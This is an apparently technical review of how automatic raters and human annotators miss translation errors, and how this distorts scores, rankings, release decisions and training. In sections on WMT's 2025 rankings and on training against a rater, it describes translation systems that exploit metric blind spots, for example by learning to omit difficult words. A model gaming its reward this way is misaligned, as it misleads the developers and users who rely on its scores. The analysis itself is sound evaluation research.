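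Annotators who were given GPT-4's list of suspected errors still read the translations themselves. Zouhar and colleagues planted nonsense words in some translations and made sure that the list did not include them. Assisted annotators marked 71% of these errors, compared with 56% for unassisted annotators. They also became more suspicious of the list after such an omission, accepting 84% of its suggestions in the document just before the planted error and 73% in the one just after.

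The annotators may still have relied on GPT-4 to identify segments without errors. GPT-4 marked no errors in 24% of segments, and the annotators added none in 88% of those. Zouhar and colleagues take this as confirmation that GPT-4 misses few errors. But people using ESA without GPT-4's help also mark few errors, so GPT-4 and the annotators could have missed the same ones.

Zouhar and colleagues propose skipping these segments, which would save almost a quarter of the annotation budget. In their data, this changed the order of only one pair of translation systems. Skipping them is therefore a reasonable way to save money when comparing systems, but a poor one when building a complete list of errors.

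### Highlights for translators who edit

Translators who correct machine translations have a stronger reason to find errors than annotators do, because the result is their own work. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) had 24 professionals edit Italian or Dutch machine translations of English medical abstracts and social media posts. A quarter saw plain text. The others saw suspicious words highlighted, based on either xCOMET's predictions, the translation model's own uncertainty about each word, or changes that at least two of three earlier translators had made.

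The researchers had planted 13 serious errors in the texts, such as swapped numbers, wrong acronyms and a missing negation.

| Source of highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% |
| xCOMET | 62% | 60% |
| Translation model's uncertainty | 100% | 60% |
| Earlier translators | 65% | 63% |

Without highlights, professionals left more than half of these errors in the text. Highlights helped, but editors still left 40% of the planted errors when every one was highlighted. In one abstract, "no significant differences" had become "significant differences". Half the editors without highlights restored the negation, but only a third did so when the error was highlighted based on the model's uncertainty. With 13 errors and six editors in each group, small differences between the groups mean little, but highlighting an error clearly doesn't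 ensure that editors correct it.

Sarti and colleagues also checked whether highlights make people edit text they would otherwise have left alone. Editors working into Italian changed 28% of the characters that xCOMET highlighted. Those who saw no highlights changed 14% of the same characters, so the highlights seem to have prompted about half of these edits. There was no such effect in Dutch, where the figures were 24% with highlights and 28% without.

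More edits did not reliably mean fewer errors. Other translators later annotated a sample of the texts under MQM and counted the remaining major errors.

| Major errors in the sample | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation before editing | 55 | 39 |
| Edited without highlights | 19 | 24 |
| Edited with xCOMET highlights | 28 | 30 |
| Edited with uncertainty highlights | 42 | 18 |
| Edited with highlights from earlier translators | 6 | 32 |

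Only three people edited each version, so one careless or very careful editor could account for much of the variation. Still, the results don't support the idea that automatic highlights make professionals more thorough in general. Most of the editors said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and one called them "more of an eye distraction".

### Combining several annotators

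Several annotators together find more errors than one does alone. If each found half of the real errors, independently of the others, two would find 75% of them between them and three would find 88%. In practice, annotators tend to miss the same difficult errors, so the gain is smaller. The combined list also includes every annotator's false marks.

A gold annotation made by majority vote keeps only the marks that at least two of three annotators made, which removes most of the false ones. But under the same assumptions, it contains exactly 50% of the real errors, the same share that one annotator finds alone.

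A third option is to count how many people marked each word. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation Through the Lens of Annotators* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) did this with six translators' edits to the QE4PE texts. All the programs tested agreed better with these counts than with one person's edits. When a single translator's edits were the standard, the leading programs scored so closely that choosing a different translator could have changed their order. The paper therefore recommends testing on several sets of annotations.

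Comparing the six translators with each other also gives a human baseline. A translator's edits matched those of the other five with an average F1 of 0.41, and individual translators' averages ranged from 0.34 to 0.47. The best version of xCOMET scored 0.37, within that range. Edits are an imperfect substitute for error marks, because translators also change acceptable wording.

That version of xCOMET used the program's confidence in each error instead of its fixed labels. On English–Italian Wikipedia texts, the standard labels had a precision of 51% to 60% but covered only 26% to 32% of the words that a translator had changed. With confidence values, a user can lower the threshold to get more flags. Across six languages, using these values raised the larger xCOMET model's best F1 from 0.41 to 0.55, although Sarti and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the test data. Part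 of xCOMET's low recall therefore comes from its strict default setting.

### How an incomplete gold annotation distorts a program's scores

A program loses precision whenever it flags a real error that the gold annotator missed. If the annotator's oversights are unrelated to the program's, the effect is simple to estimate:

measured precision = true precision × annotator's recall

For example, if 75% of a program's flags are real errors and the annotator found half of all the errors, the program's measured precision is about 38%. If the annotator found only 15%, it drops to 11%. GPT-5.4 with the new prompt had roughly that precision against WMT's ESA annotations in Italian and Chinese. WMT's annotators found 12% of the experts' errors in the Russian data, so 15% is plausible. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.4 was right, since a program that raised more false alarms could get the same precision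 when measured against a more thorough annotator.

A program's recall, by contrast, looks better than it is, because hurried annotators mostly mark the obvious errors, which are also the easiest for programs to find.

Together, the two effects can reverse a comparison between programs. Suppose a segment has six real errors. A cautious program flags only the most obvious one. A thorough program flags five passages, four of which are real errors, including the obvious one. A hurried annotator marks only the obvious error, while an expert marks four errors, three of which the thorough program also flagged.

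| Gold annotation | Cautious program: precision / recall / F1 | Thorough program: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried annotator, 1 error | 100% / 100% / 100% | 20% / 100% / 33% |
| Expert, 4 errors | 100% / 25% / 40% | 60% / 75% / 67% |
| All 6 real errors | 100% / 17% / 29% | 80% / 67% / 73% |

When the two programs are scored against the hurried annotator's labels, the one that flags few errors looks perfect and the one that flags many looks poor. The program that flags many errors scores higher than the other when the expert's labels are used instead, but its measured precision is still lower than it should be.

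Incomplete human annotations may harm training as well as testing. In early experiments for *North Small Translate*, Cohere trained its model to detect errors using only human labels, and it was barely better than the untrained baseline. The developers suspect the human annotations were inconsistent, and they switched to labels from a strong language model.

Using a program to complete the gold annotation can bias the annotation toward that program. Annotators who start from GPT-4's marks keep most of them, so GPT-4 would score well against the finished list even if some of those marks were wrong. For this reason, Zouhar and colleagues advise against using AI-assisted annotations to test automatic raters. They noticed a related bias in their own results, where both GPT-4's marks and the assisted annotators' scores ranked a GPT-4-based translation system first.

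## What missed errors do to scores, rankings and release decisions

Many users of an automatic rater don't need a complete list of errors. A developer may only want to know which of two systems translates better, and a rater can often rank them correctly even if it misses most errors. Missed errors do more harm when a publisher uses the rater to decide which texts to release without a human check, or when a translation model is trained on the rater's scores.

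### When missed errors change a ranking

If a rater finds half of the errors in every system's output, each system's penalty halves and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if the rater finds some kinds of error more often than others. The scores in the example below use the MQM weights of 5 for a major error and 1 for a minor one, so lower is better.

| System | Major errors | Minor errors | True score | Score at 50% recall | Score at 80% major and 20% minor recall |
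|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 14 | 7 | 8.8 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 15 | 7.5 | 6.0 |

Suppose system A makes 2 major and 4 minor errors, and system B makes 1 major and 10 minor errors. If a major error counts for 5 penalty points and a minor error for 1, A is slightly better, with 14 points to B's 15. A stays ahead when recall is 50% for all errors. But if recall is 80% for major errors and 20% for minor ones, A gets 2 × 0.8 × 5 + 4 × 0.2 = 8.8 points and B gets 1 × 0.8 × 5 + 10 × 0.2 = 6.0, so B ranks first. A stays ahead only if recall on minor errors is more than five sixths of recall on major ones. Raters that agree with people much less on minor errors than on major ones, like the models in the Apple study, could easily fall short of that.

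This reversal is less alarming because a reader who cares mainly about meaning might prefer B anyway, since it has half as many major errors. With uneven recall, a major error counts for 4 points on average and a minor one for 0.2, so a major error carries the weight of 20 minor ones instead of 5.

Uneven recall among major errors can make the worse system look better. Suppose system C makes two major mistranslations and system D leaves out three important phrases. At five penalty points per major error, their true scores are 10 and 15, so C is better. If the rater finds 80% of mistranslations but only 20% of omissions, C gets 8 points on average and D gets 3. A larger test set would not correct the ranking, because the rater would still miss most omissions.

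Random misses average out, but only over many segments. Suppose one translation of a segment has one error and another has two errors of the same severity. If the rater has a 50% chance of finding each error, the better translation gets the better score in 50% of cases, the two tie in 37.5%, and the worse translation gets the better score in 12.5%. If two systems differed like this in each of 100 segments, their total scores would almost never be in the wrong order.

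### Ranking systems and ranking segments at WMT 2025

In WMT's 2025 task on predicting scores, language models ranked whole systems well and single translations poorly. Lavie and colleagues measured how closely each automatic rater agreed with human scores in 14 language pairs. For systems, they compared how confident the rater and the humans were that one system was better than another. For single translations, they counted how often the rater and the annotator agreed on which of two translations was better, or that the two were equal. A perfect rater would get 1 on both measures.

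| Rater | Human reference translation | Agreement on systems | Agreement on segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | not used | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | not used | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | not used | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | required | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | required | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| CometKiwi | not used | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Control that reads only the source | not used | 0.509 | 0.193 |

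GPT-4.1, which used no reference translation, was the best rater for comparing systems. At rating individual segments, it did worse than chrF, an older program that counts the character sequences a translation shares with the reference. The best rater of segments was YiSi-1, which compares the meaning of the words in the translation and the reference.

The control doesn't use the translations as input, so it gives every translation of a segment the same score. It is right about a pair of translations only when the annotator also scored them equally, which explains its very low segment result. CometKiwi ranked systems barely better than this control, so the good results of some quality estimation programs don't hold for all of them.

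Random misses are one possible reason for the language models' weak segment results. Another is that the models may often give round scores, which produce many ties. Lavie and colleagues did not find out why the older programs did so well. They point out that the 2025 texts were harder and longer than before, which left fewer segments to score.

The older programs also depend on a good reference. YiSi-1's agreement on systems was 0.16 lower in three language pairs with poor references than in five with excellent ones. On segments, GEMBA-v2 had the best quality estimation result, only 0.025 below YiSi-1's. No rater in the table was reliable on single segments.

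A developer comparing a new version of a system with the old one also needs to know how large a difference in scores must be to matter. Lavie and colleagues estimated two thresholds for each rater. A difference above the lower threshold has at least an 80% chance of being statistically significant in the rater's own scores, and one above the higher threshold has at least an 80% chance of reflecting a significant difference in human scores.

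| Rater | Significant in the rater's scores | Significant in human scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| GEMBA-v2 | 0.71 | 2.1 |
| CometKiwi | 0.0046 | 0.048 |

If GPT-4.1 scores a new version of a translation system 3 points higher than the old one, the difference will usually pass a significance test, but the developer would need twice that difference to be fairly confident that people would agree. The test only shows that GPT-4.1 would probably rank the two versions the same way on similar texts, which could be true even if it regularly misses omissions.

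### Why scores can agree when the marks don't

Lavie and colleagues could not fully analyse a second round of human scores because the scores arrived too late. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) tested human annotators in the same way as automatic raters. The best automatic raters often agreed with the human gold scores at least as well as other human annotators did.

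This is consistent with the lead that professionals still had in marking errors in German translations, because a good score doesn't require finding the right errors. Suppose an annotator marks three minor errors in a segment. A program finds one of them and raises two false alarms, while a second annotator finds two of them and marks another passage as a major error.

| Rater | Marks that match | Other marks | Score | Precision | Recall |
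|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator (gold) | – | – | 3 | – | – |
| Program | 1 minor | 2 minor | 3 | 33% | 33% |
| Second annotator | 2 minor | 1 major | 7 | 67% | 67% |

The program's score is exactly right because its two false alarms offset its two misses. The second annotator finds twice as many of the errors, but their score is 4 points off.

Such a perfect match would be luck in a single segment. Over many segments, scores can agree well for a more systematic reason. A rater that always found 30% of the penalty points would rank all translations correctly despite missing most errors. Programs trained on many people's ratings, like COMET, also predict a typical annotator's rating, whereas a single annotator may be unusually strict or lenient. Parity in scores is therefore useful for comparing systems, but it is weak evidence that a program can find the errors a translator needs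 to fix.

### Publishing without a human check

A publisher might release every segment in which a rater marks no errors and send the rest to a translator. Recall then determines how many faulty segments get through. If a rater finds each error with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that a segment with k errors passes as clean is:

(1 − r)^k

At 30% recall, a segment with one error passes 70% of the time, a segment with two errors 49% of the time and a segment with five errors 17% of the time. Segments with a single error are the hardest to stop, and they become more common as translation systems improve.

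Suppose that half of all segments contain exactly one error, the others contain none, and the rater raises no false alarms. Out of 100 segments, the publisher releases all 50 clean ones and some of the 50 faulty ones:

| Recall | Faulty segments released | Share of released segments with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no check) | 50 | 50% |
| 30% | 35 | 41% |
| 50% | 25 | 33% |
| 80% | 10 | 17% |
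| 90% | 5 | 9% |

The experiment by Riley and colleagues implied that the raters of 2023 had a recall of about 30%. A publisher who relied on such a rater would reduce the share of faulty segments only from 50% to 41%. Human checkers would not solve the problem either. If a careful expert finds 57% to 68% of real errors, as estimated earlier, 24% to 30% of the segments the expert passes would still contain an error.

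False alarms don't change these percentages if they are equally common in clean and faulty segments. They only reduce the number of segments the publisher can release and increase the translator's work.

Assuming that a rater misses each error independently is optimistic, because errors in the same segment are often of the same kind. Suppose a rater finds 60% of the errors in half of the faulty segments and none in the other half, where all the errors are omissions. Its average recall is still 30%, but a segment with five errors now passes 51% of the time instead of 17%, because the segments with omissions always pass.

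### How well do raters recognise error-free translations?

*Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether automatic metrics give top scores to translations in which WMT's professional annotators had marked no errors. GEMBA-MQM, which used GPT-4 and no reference translations, had the highest F1 in all three language pairs.

| WMT 2023 data | Segments with a marked error | Such segments among those GEMBA-MQM passed | Error-free segments GEMBA-MQM passed |
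|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 75% | 48% | 70% |
| Hebrew–English | 49% | 29% | 65% |

In Chinese–English, 63% of the segments that GEMBA-MQM passed had a marked error.

By the same figures, GEMBA-MQM passed about 22% of the faulty English–German segments. At 30% recall, the formula gives a segment with four errors a 24% chance of passing, so a rater can stop most faulty paragraphs even if it misses most of the errors in them. But three quarters of the German segments were faulty, so faulty segments still made up almost half of everything the program passed.

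xCOMET-XL was more cautious. Only 28% of the German segments it passed had a marked error, but it also rejected 60% of the error-free ones.

GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may do much better. WMT26 (2026) made recognizing error-free segments a separate task. It counts a segment as error-free if the annotator gave it at least 85 out of 100 and marked no error span. Raters may not use a reference, because a publisher who already had a human translation wouldn't need a machine one.

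WMT measures success with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for decisions no better than chance:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of clean segments that the rater passes, TN the faulty ones it stops, FP the faulty ones it passes and FN the clean ones it stops. The rater with 30% recall in the earlier example passes 50 clean and 35 faulty segments and stops 15 faulty ones, which gives an MCC of 0.42. Its F1 is 74%, but a rater that passed every segment would get an F1 of 67% and an MCC of 0.

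The MCC gives equal weight to faulty segments that pass and clean segments that go to a translator. A publisher of medical leaflets would care much more about the faulty segments that pass, so WMT also plans to report precision and recall.

WMT has not published results on its page for the task, and Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, were still waiting for them in November. Their entry asks GPT-5.4 for a quality score without a list of errors, and passes a segment if the score is above a threshold. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* describes a program that passes a segment only if it finds no errors. A publisher can make a score-based check stricter by raising the threshold, but a program like FACET has no such setting to adjust when it misses an error.

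The best threshold, however, depends on how strict the annotators are. Garland and Berger had only older annotations to work with and didn't know how strict the new annotators would be. When two of their prompts separated good and bad translations about equally well, they chose the one whose MCC changed less when they moved the threshold. This gave up a little performance on the old data for a better chance of doing well on the new data.

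Errors that annotators miss also distort these labels. If half of all segments contain one error and the annotator finds half of these errors, the annotator labels 75 of 100 segments as error-free, 25 of them wrongly. A program that copied all the annotator's decisions would get an MCC of 1, even though a third of the segments it labeled error-free would contain an error.

### Catching the worst translations

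A publisher who accepts small errors may still want a rater to catch very bad translations. Lavie and colleagues tested whether raters could identify translations that an annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. They chose the threshold for each rater that gave the highest F1 on the test data, so the results somewhat overstate how well the raters would perform on new data.

| F1 on very bad translations | Egyptian Arabic | Serbian | Estonian | Icelandic | Russian |
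|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | 98% | 86% | 24% | 46% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 74% | 23% | 54% | 15% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 73% | 19% | 49% | 16% |
| CometKiwi | 84% | 55% | 14% | 41% | 13% |
| GEMBA-v2 | 76% | 29% | 13% | 47% | 14% |
| Control that reads only the source | 76% | 8% | 14% | 26% | 13% |

On Arabic, even the control that is not given the translation scores 76%. Rejecting every translation would give the same score if about 61% of them were very bad, which is close to the Apple team's estimate of how many were in the wrong variety of Arabic. Despite their high scores, Claude 4 and GEMBA-v2 were therefore hardly better than no check.

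In Serbian, many of the failures were translations in the Latin alphabet when WMT had asked for Cyrillic. The language models caught most of the very bad Serbian translations, and a simple alphabet check could catch more. In Estonian, Icelandic and Russian, where the wrong language or script was not the main problem, the best language models did about as well as the second human annotator. But neither did well, because two annotators often disagreed about which translations were very bad.

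### What happens when a model learns from the rater

Developers use raters to train translation models, as well as to score existing translations for rankings and release checks. Training changes which errors a model makes, because the model learns to avoid errors that lower its score but isn't penalized for those the rater misses.

Suppose a model makes five mistranslations and five omissions per page, and the rater finds 80% of the mistranslations but only 20% of the omissions. Suppose also that training against the rater removes four of the mistranslations and none of the omissions.

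| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslations | 5 | 1 |
| Omissions | 5 | 5 |
| Errors the rater finds, on average | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Recall | 50% | 30% |

The real number of errors falls by 40%, but the number the rater finds falls by 64%, so the rater's scores overstate how much the translations have improved. The rater's recall is also now lower than in any test run before the training.

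Training a model on the rater's scores can also make its translations worse. If the model hasn't learned the German for "chard", it can output a wrong word, such as "Schmalz", or leave the word out. Both are major errors with a penalty of 5 points, but with these recall rates the rater deducts 4 points on average for the wrong word and 1 point for the omission. The model would therefore learn to leave out difficult words.

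### WMT's preliminary ranking and the official one

Before the human results of WMT's 2025 evaluation of translation systems were ready, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published a ranking called AutoRank in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. For most language pairs, it combined scores from MetricX, xCOMET, CometKiwi and two language models. Kocmi and colleagues warned that the ranking might favour systems that generate several translations and keep the one with the best automatic score, and that some developers had trained their systems on the same automatic raters.

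Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, came first in AutoRank, the automatic ranking, in every human-evaluated language pair except English–Bhojpuri. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human annotators gave it the best average score of any machine system only in English–Korean. In Icelandic, they gave it 63.2, compared with 77.6 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was in the top group in 14 of the 16 pairs. The paper suggests that Shy-hunyuan-MT's automatic and human rankings may differ because its developers trained it with rewards from the automatic metrics xCOMET and GEMBA.

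Among systems that met WMT's limits on size and openness, Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best in ten language pairs, so the training did not produce a bad system. The automatic ranking mainly made it look better than it was.

Lavie and colleagues found further evidence that optimisation distorts rankings. When they excluded the translation systems that might have trained on automatic scores and compared the raters again, COMET's agreement with the human ranking rose from 0.71 to 0.77 and MetricX-25's from 0.71 to 0.76, while GPT-4.1's hardly changed. Agreement for a control program that reads only the translation rose from 0.57 to 0.68. The optimised systems may have learned to produce text that looks good on its own, whether or not it matches the source. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any rater used in its training.

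The differences were largest in Egyptian Arabic, where the raters had also missed that many translations were in the wrong variety of Arabic. A lower AutoRank is better, while human scores go up to 100.

| System | AutoRank | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Wenyiil | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Algharb | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| GemTrans | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.7 | 77.0 |
| Command A | 8.6 | 74.0 |

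The human annotators gave the four systems at the top of AutoRank less than 4 points each. But not all the raters behind AutoRank made this mistake. GPT-4.1, one of the two language models that acted as judges, gave its five highest scores to the same five machine systems as the annotators did. One of the five was GPT-4.1 itself, which the annotators also ranked first among the machines.

GPT-4.1 still gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75 out of 100, only 9 points less than it gave its own translations. These scores were good enough to pick out the better systems, but a publisher who released everything above 70 would have published translations that Egyptian readers considered worthless.

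Automatic scores also determined which systems the annotators evaluated. WMT could afford human evaluation of about 18 systems per language pair and used AutoRank to choose them. AutoRank was the official result for the rest. If the automatic metrics scored a good system too low for it to be chosen, the annotators never evaluated it and could not correct the mistake.

### Choosing the best of many translations

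A rater can distort results even if nobody trains a model on its scores. A program that picks the highest-scoring translation out of many tends to pick one whose errors the rater missed.

*In the Blind* describes a team that used seven models to produce up to 26 translations of each of 3,277 documents. The team then used MetricX and CometKiwi, without reference translations, to choose the best translation of each document. A language check flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language, nine of them incorrectly.

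Of 198 documents to be translated into Kazakh, 54 came out in the wrong language, nearly always Russian. For Belarusian, 63 came out in the wrong language, mostly Ukrainian. A third rater, xCOMET, also missed the problem. Choosing the translation most similar to the other leading candidates still left 87 documents in the wrong language, because several candidates often shared the mistake. Subtracting points whenever a language check detected a language other than the one requested solved the problem.

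Even among translations in the right language, automatic raters are weakest when the translations are all good and so hardest to choose between. The team compared automatic and human scores for the best translations from WMT 2025, which had an average human score of 94. The correlation was 0.50 for MetricX, 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi. Agrawal and colleagues had found a similar drop in German. When all translations of a segment were free of major errors, xCOMET-XL's correlation with human scores fell from 0.46 to 0.25, and GEMBA-MQM's fell from 0.46 to 0.37.

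Some of this drop in correlation is a statistical effect, since correlations shrink when all the scores are close together. But we would also expect a drop from raters that miss minor errors, because only those errors distinguish one good translation from another.

WMT's annotators later scored the team's final choices. The results were about as good as those of the best systems in the competition when the selection program had kept a translation from one of the strongest models, but up to 17 points worse when it hadn't. The program therefore sometimes passed over a much better translation.

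### Training on a judge's labels

Cohere used a language model as a judge at almost every stage of training its translation model. According to *North Small Translate*, the judge marked errors in a draft, another model corrected them, and the two repeated this until no major errors remained or they had made ten attempts. The translation model then learned to prefer the corrected version. If the judge found no errors in a draft, Cohere dropped the example as too easy, so a flawed draft was also dropped if the judge missed all its errors.

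In a later stage, Cohere used the judge's scores directly as the reward. This made the model convey the source more faithfully, but worsened translations in a few languages with little training data. Cohere attributes the decline to the judge's weakness in those languages and added another round of training to reverse it.

Cohere noticed the damage in those languages, but a blind spot that affects every language would be harder to detect, because Cohere also tracked the model's progress with GEMBA scores. On WMT's 2026 texts, GEMBA gave the finished model 83.6 points and Command A+, the general model built on the same foundation, 76.5. On an older set of texts, xCOMET gave the finished model 80.6 and Command A+ 81.0. The different texts may explain part of this disagreement, but it would also arise if the model had learned to produce translations that one kind of rater scores highly. Human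 scores would be needed to tell how much of the 7-point gain is real.

Cohere also used a strong judge's labels to train the model to detect errors, after human labels had barely helped. This choice is reasonable because a judge is more consistent than a group of annotators, and models with the best prompts now find about as many errors as a second professional. But the trained detector will tend to miss whatever the judge missed. If the judge finds 60% of the real errors and the detector learns to reproduce 80% of the judge's correct marks, the detector finds 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the real errors, plus any it finds on its own. Its recall against the judge's labels would still be about 80%.

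## Automatic raters as judges of other AI output

Developers also use language models, which researchers call model judges in this role, to rate summaries, program code, chatbot answers and research papers. As in translation, a model judge and a person often mark different errors, and someone has to check which is right. Whether the model or the person is more accurate depends heavily on the people in the comparison, who range from hurried crowd workers to experts.

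### Marking errors in other kinds of text

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models' marks with human ones on three marking tasks. Its F1 score requires marks to have the same error category and gives partial credit for partial overlap.

| Task | Human annotators | Marks per text: humans | Marks per text: models | Best model's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
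| Errors in weather, phone and football texts written from data | crowd workers who had passed a test | 2.5 | 1.2–2.7 | 0.33 |
| Translation errors, WMT 2024 | professional translators using ESA | 0.7 | 0.8–2.3 | 0.26 |
| Propaganda techniques in news articles | experts | 14.2 | 2.4–18.5 | 0.14 |

In the translation task, every model made more marks than the professionals, who left 66% of the translations unmarked. In the propaganda task, five of the six models made at most 8 marks per article, which is just over half the experts' number.

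Agreement between people also varied. On the texts written from data, the three best models mostly agreed with a crowd worker at least as well as two people agreed with each other. On propaganda, experts scored 0.31 on gamma, an agreement measure where 1 is perfect, and the best model scored 0.20. Kasner and colleagues report no human agreement figure for translation because few translations had two annotations.

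Seven of the researchers then checked a sample of marks on the texts written from data. They judged 52 of 108 marks by the model and 49 of 108 marks by crowd workers fully correct. The correct model marks often had no human counterpart, and only 51% of their text overlapped with human marks, even ignoring the error category.

Multiplying the number of marks per text by the share that were correct gives a rough estimate of how many correct marks each rater made. Crowd workers made 2.5 marks per text, of which 45% were correct, or about 1.1 correct marks. Gemini 2.0 made 2.1 marks per text, and 12 of the 18 checked were correct, which implies about 1.4 correct marks. DeepSeek-R1 was nearly as precise but made only 1.2 marks per text, or about 0.7 correct ones. With only 18 marks checked per model, drawn evenly from the six error categories, these estimates are too rough to rank the raters,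 but they give no sign that the crowd workers found far more than the best model.

### When programs find more errors than people

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (OpenAI, 2024) compared paid human reviewers with ChatGPT and with CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code. Both models caught many more of the bugs OpenAI had inserted than the reviewers did. The reviewers took a median of 50 minutes per task, but they wrote fewer comments than the models and sometimes lacked the necessary specialist knowledge. OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to their short reviews and warned that better reviewers might do better. Similarly, WMT's quick ESA annotators did worse than GPT-5.4 because they marked very little.

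Later tests with planted errors show that the choice of system matters a great deal. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Most models also had trouble finding omissions in translations. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the systems may also have flagged many passages that contained no error.

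In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the Stanford Agentic Reviewer found 41% of 177 errors planted in astrophysics papers. It found about half of the numerical and mathematical errors but only 9% of the faulty citations. The best system tested, Skepthical, found about 71% overall, while two open models built to review machine-learning papers found at most 2.3%.

Only the OpenAI experiment directly compares models with people, so it is the best evidence here that a model can find more errors than paid reviewers. It doesn't show that a model can find more errors than a careful specialist.

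### The alternative annotator test

A developer who wants to replace human annotators with an automatic judge needs a rule for deciding when the judge is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes one that requires at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. Suppose annotators A, B and C and a judge each label the same 100 chatbot answers as acceptable or unacceptable.

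1. Leave out C. For each answer, calculate the share of the remaining annotators, A and B, who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with C.
2. Count who did better. Suppose the judge did better on 15 answers, C did better on 20, and they tied on 65. Ties count for both, so the judge did at least as well as C on 80% of the answers, and C did at least as well as the judge on 85%.
3. Subtract an allowance from C's figure, because a judge is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 20 percentage points if the annotators are experts, 15 if they are skilled workers and 10 if they are crowd workers. For experts, the bar drops from 85% to 65%.
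4. Test whether the judge's 80% is significantly above the bar. A paired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.007, so the judge beats C. With an allowance of 10 points, the bar would be 75%, and the judge would fail with a p-value of about 0.20.
5. Do the same with A left out and then with B left out, and correct for having run three tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, which here means two of the three.

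Although the judge in this example did slightly worse than C, it passes. Calderon and colleagues intend this, since they accept a small loss of quality in return for much cheaper labels.

The test covered six models and ten datasets. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with at least one form of prompt, but the results depended on exactly what the model had to judge. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour features but struggled with shape features.

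### Why weak annotators make a pass less meaningful

The test compares the judge with the available annotators, so it is easier to pass when they are poor. If all three annotators and the judge labelled the answers by tossing a coin, the judge and C would tie on 75% of answers on average and each would do better on 12.5%. Each would therefore do at least as well as the other on 87.5%. With an allowance of 20 points, the judge would have to beat only 67.5%, and with 100 answers it would usually pass. More answers would make a pass even more likely, because the judge's true figure is above 67.5%.

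Such a pass is technically correct, since the judge is no worse than another annotator answering at random, but it doesn't show whether the judge can recognise a bad answer. The same caution applies to the Apple team's web texts, where Gemini matched the human annotators on major errors but the annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.20.

A judge can still fail when the annotators agree poorly. In simulations, Calderon and colleagues found that when both the annotators and the judge are noisy, the judge needs more items to pass, because chance decides more of the comparisons. They advise researchers to report how well the annotators agree and, if agreement is low, to use more items and an allowance below 10 points. A smaller allowance makes the coin-tossing judge less likely to pass, but random labels are not a useful standard at any setting.

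A judge can also do well by rarely finding fault. In a dataset of news summaries, annotators gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency with the source. Mistral-v3, a small model, gave similarly lopsided scores and was the only one to pass when judging consistency without worked examples. Yet across the whole dataset, its scores correlated at only 0.12 with the human ones.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a successor that doesn't need the same people to label every item. It draws at least three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's label, and checks whether agreement falls by more than a set margin. By default, disagreement may grow by a tenth, so it may rise from 0.20 to 0.22 if human agreement is 0.8, and from 0.80 to 0.88 if human agreement is 0.2. The test therefore allows the largest drop in agreement where people agree least, and Omar and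 colleagues recommend it only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

They ran it on 20 datasets with 18 models. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or in 95 when each used its best prompt. The method could test few of WMT's 2026 annotations, because it needs three human labels per item and most items have only one.

Both tests treat the annotators' shared judgments as the truth, which is a problem if people miss many errors. Calderon and colleagues prove that for category labels, the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority's answer. If only one of three annotators notices a missing condition in a contract, a judge that also notices it disagrees with the majority and scores lower. So neither test can show that a judge finds real errors that most people overlook.

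### Correcting a judge with a human-labeled sample

A judge that misses many errors can still help to estimate how common they are. One first has people label a sample of outputs, to learn how often the judge is wrong in each direction. The correction is the formula that Edwards and colleagues explain for medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

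When a judge is used to estimate the share of faulty outputs, its sensitivity, or recall, is the share of faulty outputs it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound outputs it passes.

Suppose a judge flags 30% of 10,000 chatbot answers. People label a random sample of 200 from all 10,000 and find 80 faulty and 120 sound. The judge had flagged 48 of the 80 faulty answers and 12 of the 120 sound ones, so its sensitivity is 60% and its specificity is 90%.

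true rate = (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.50 = 40%

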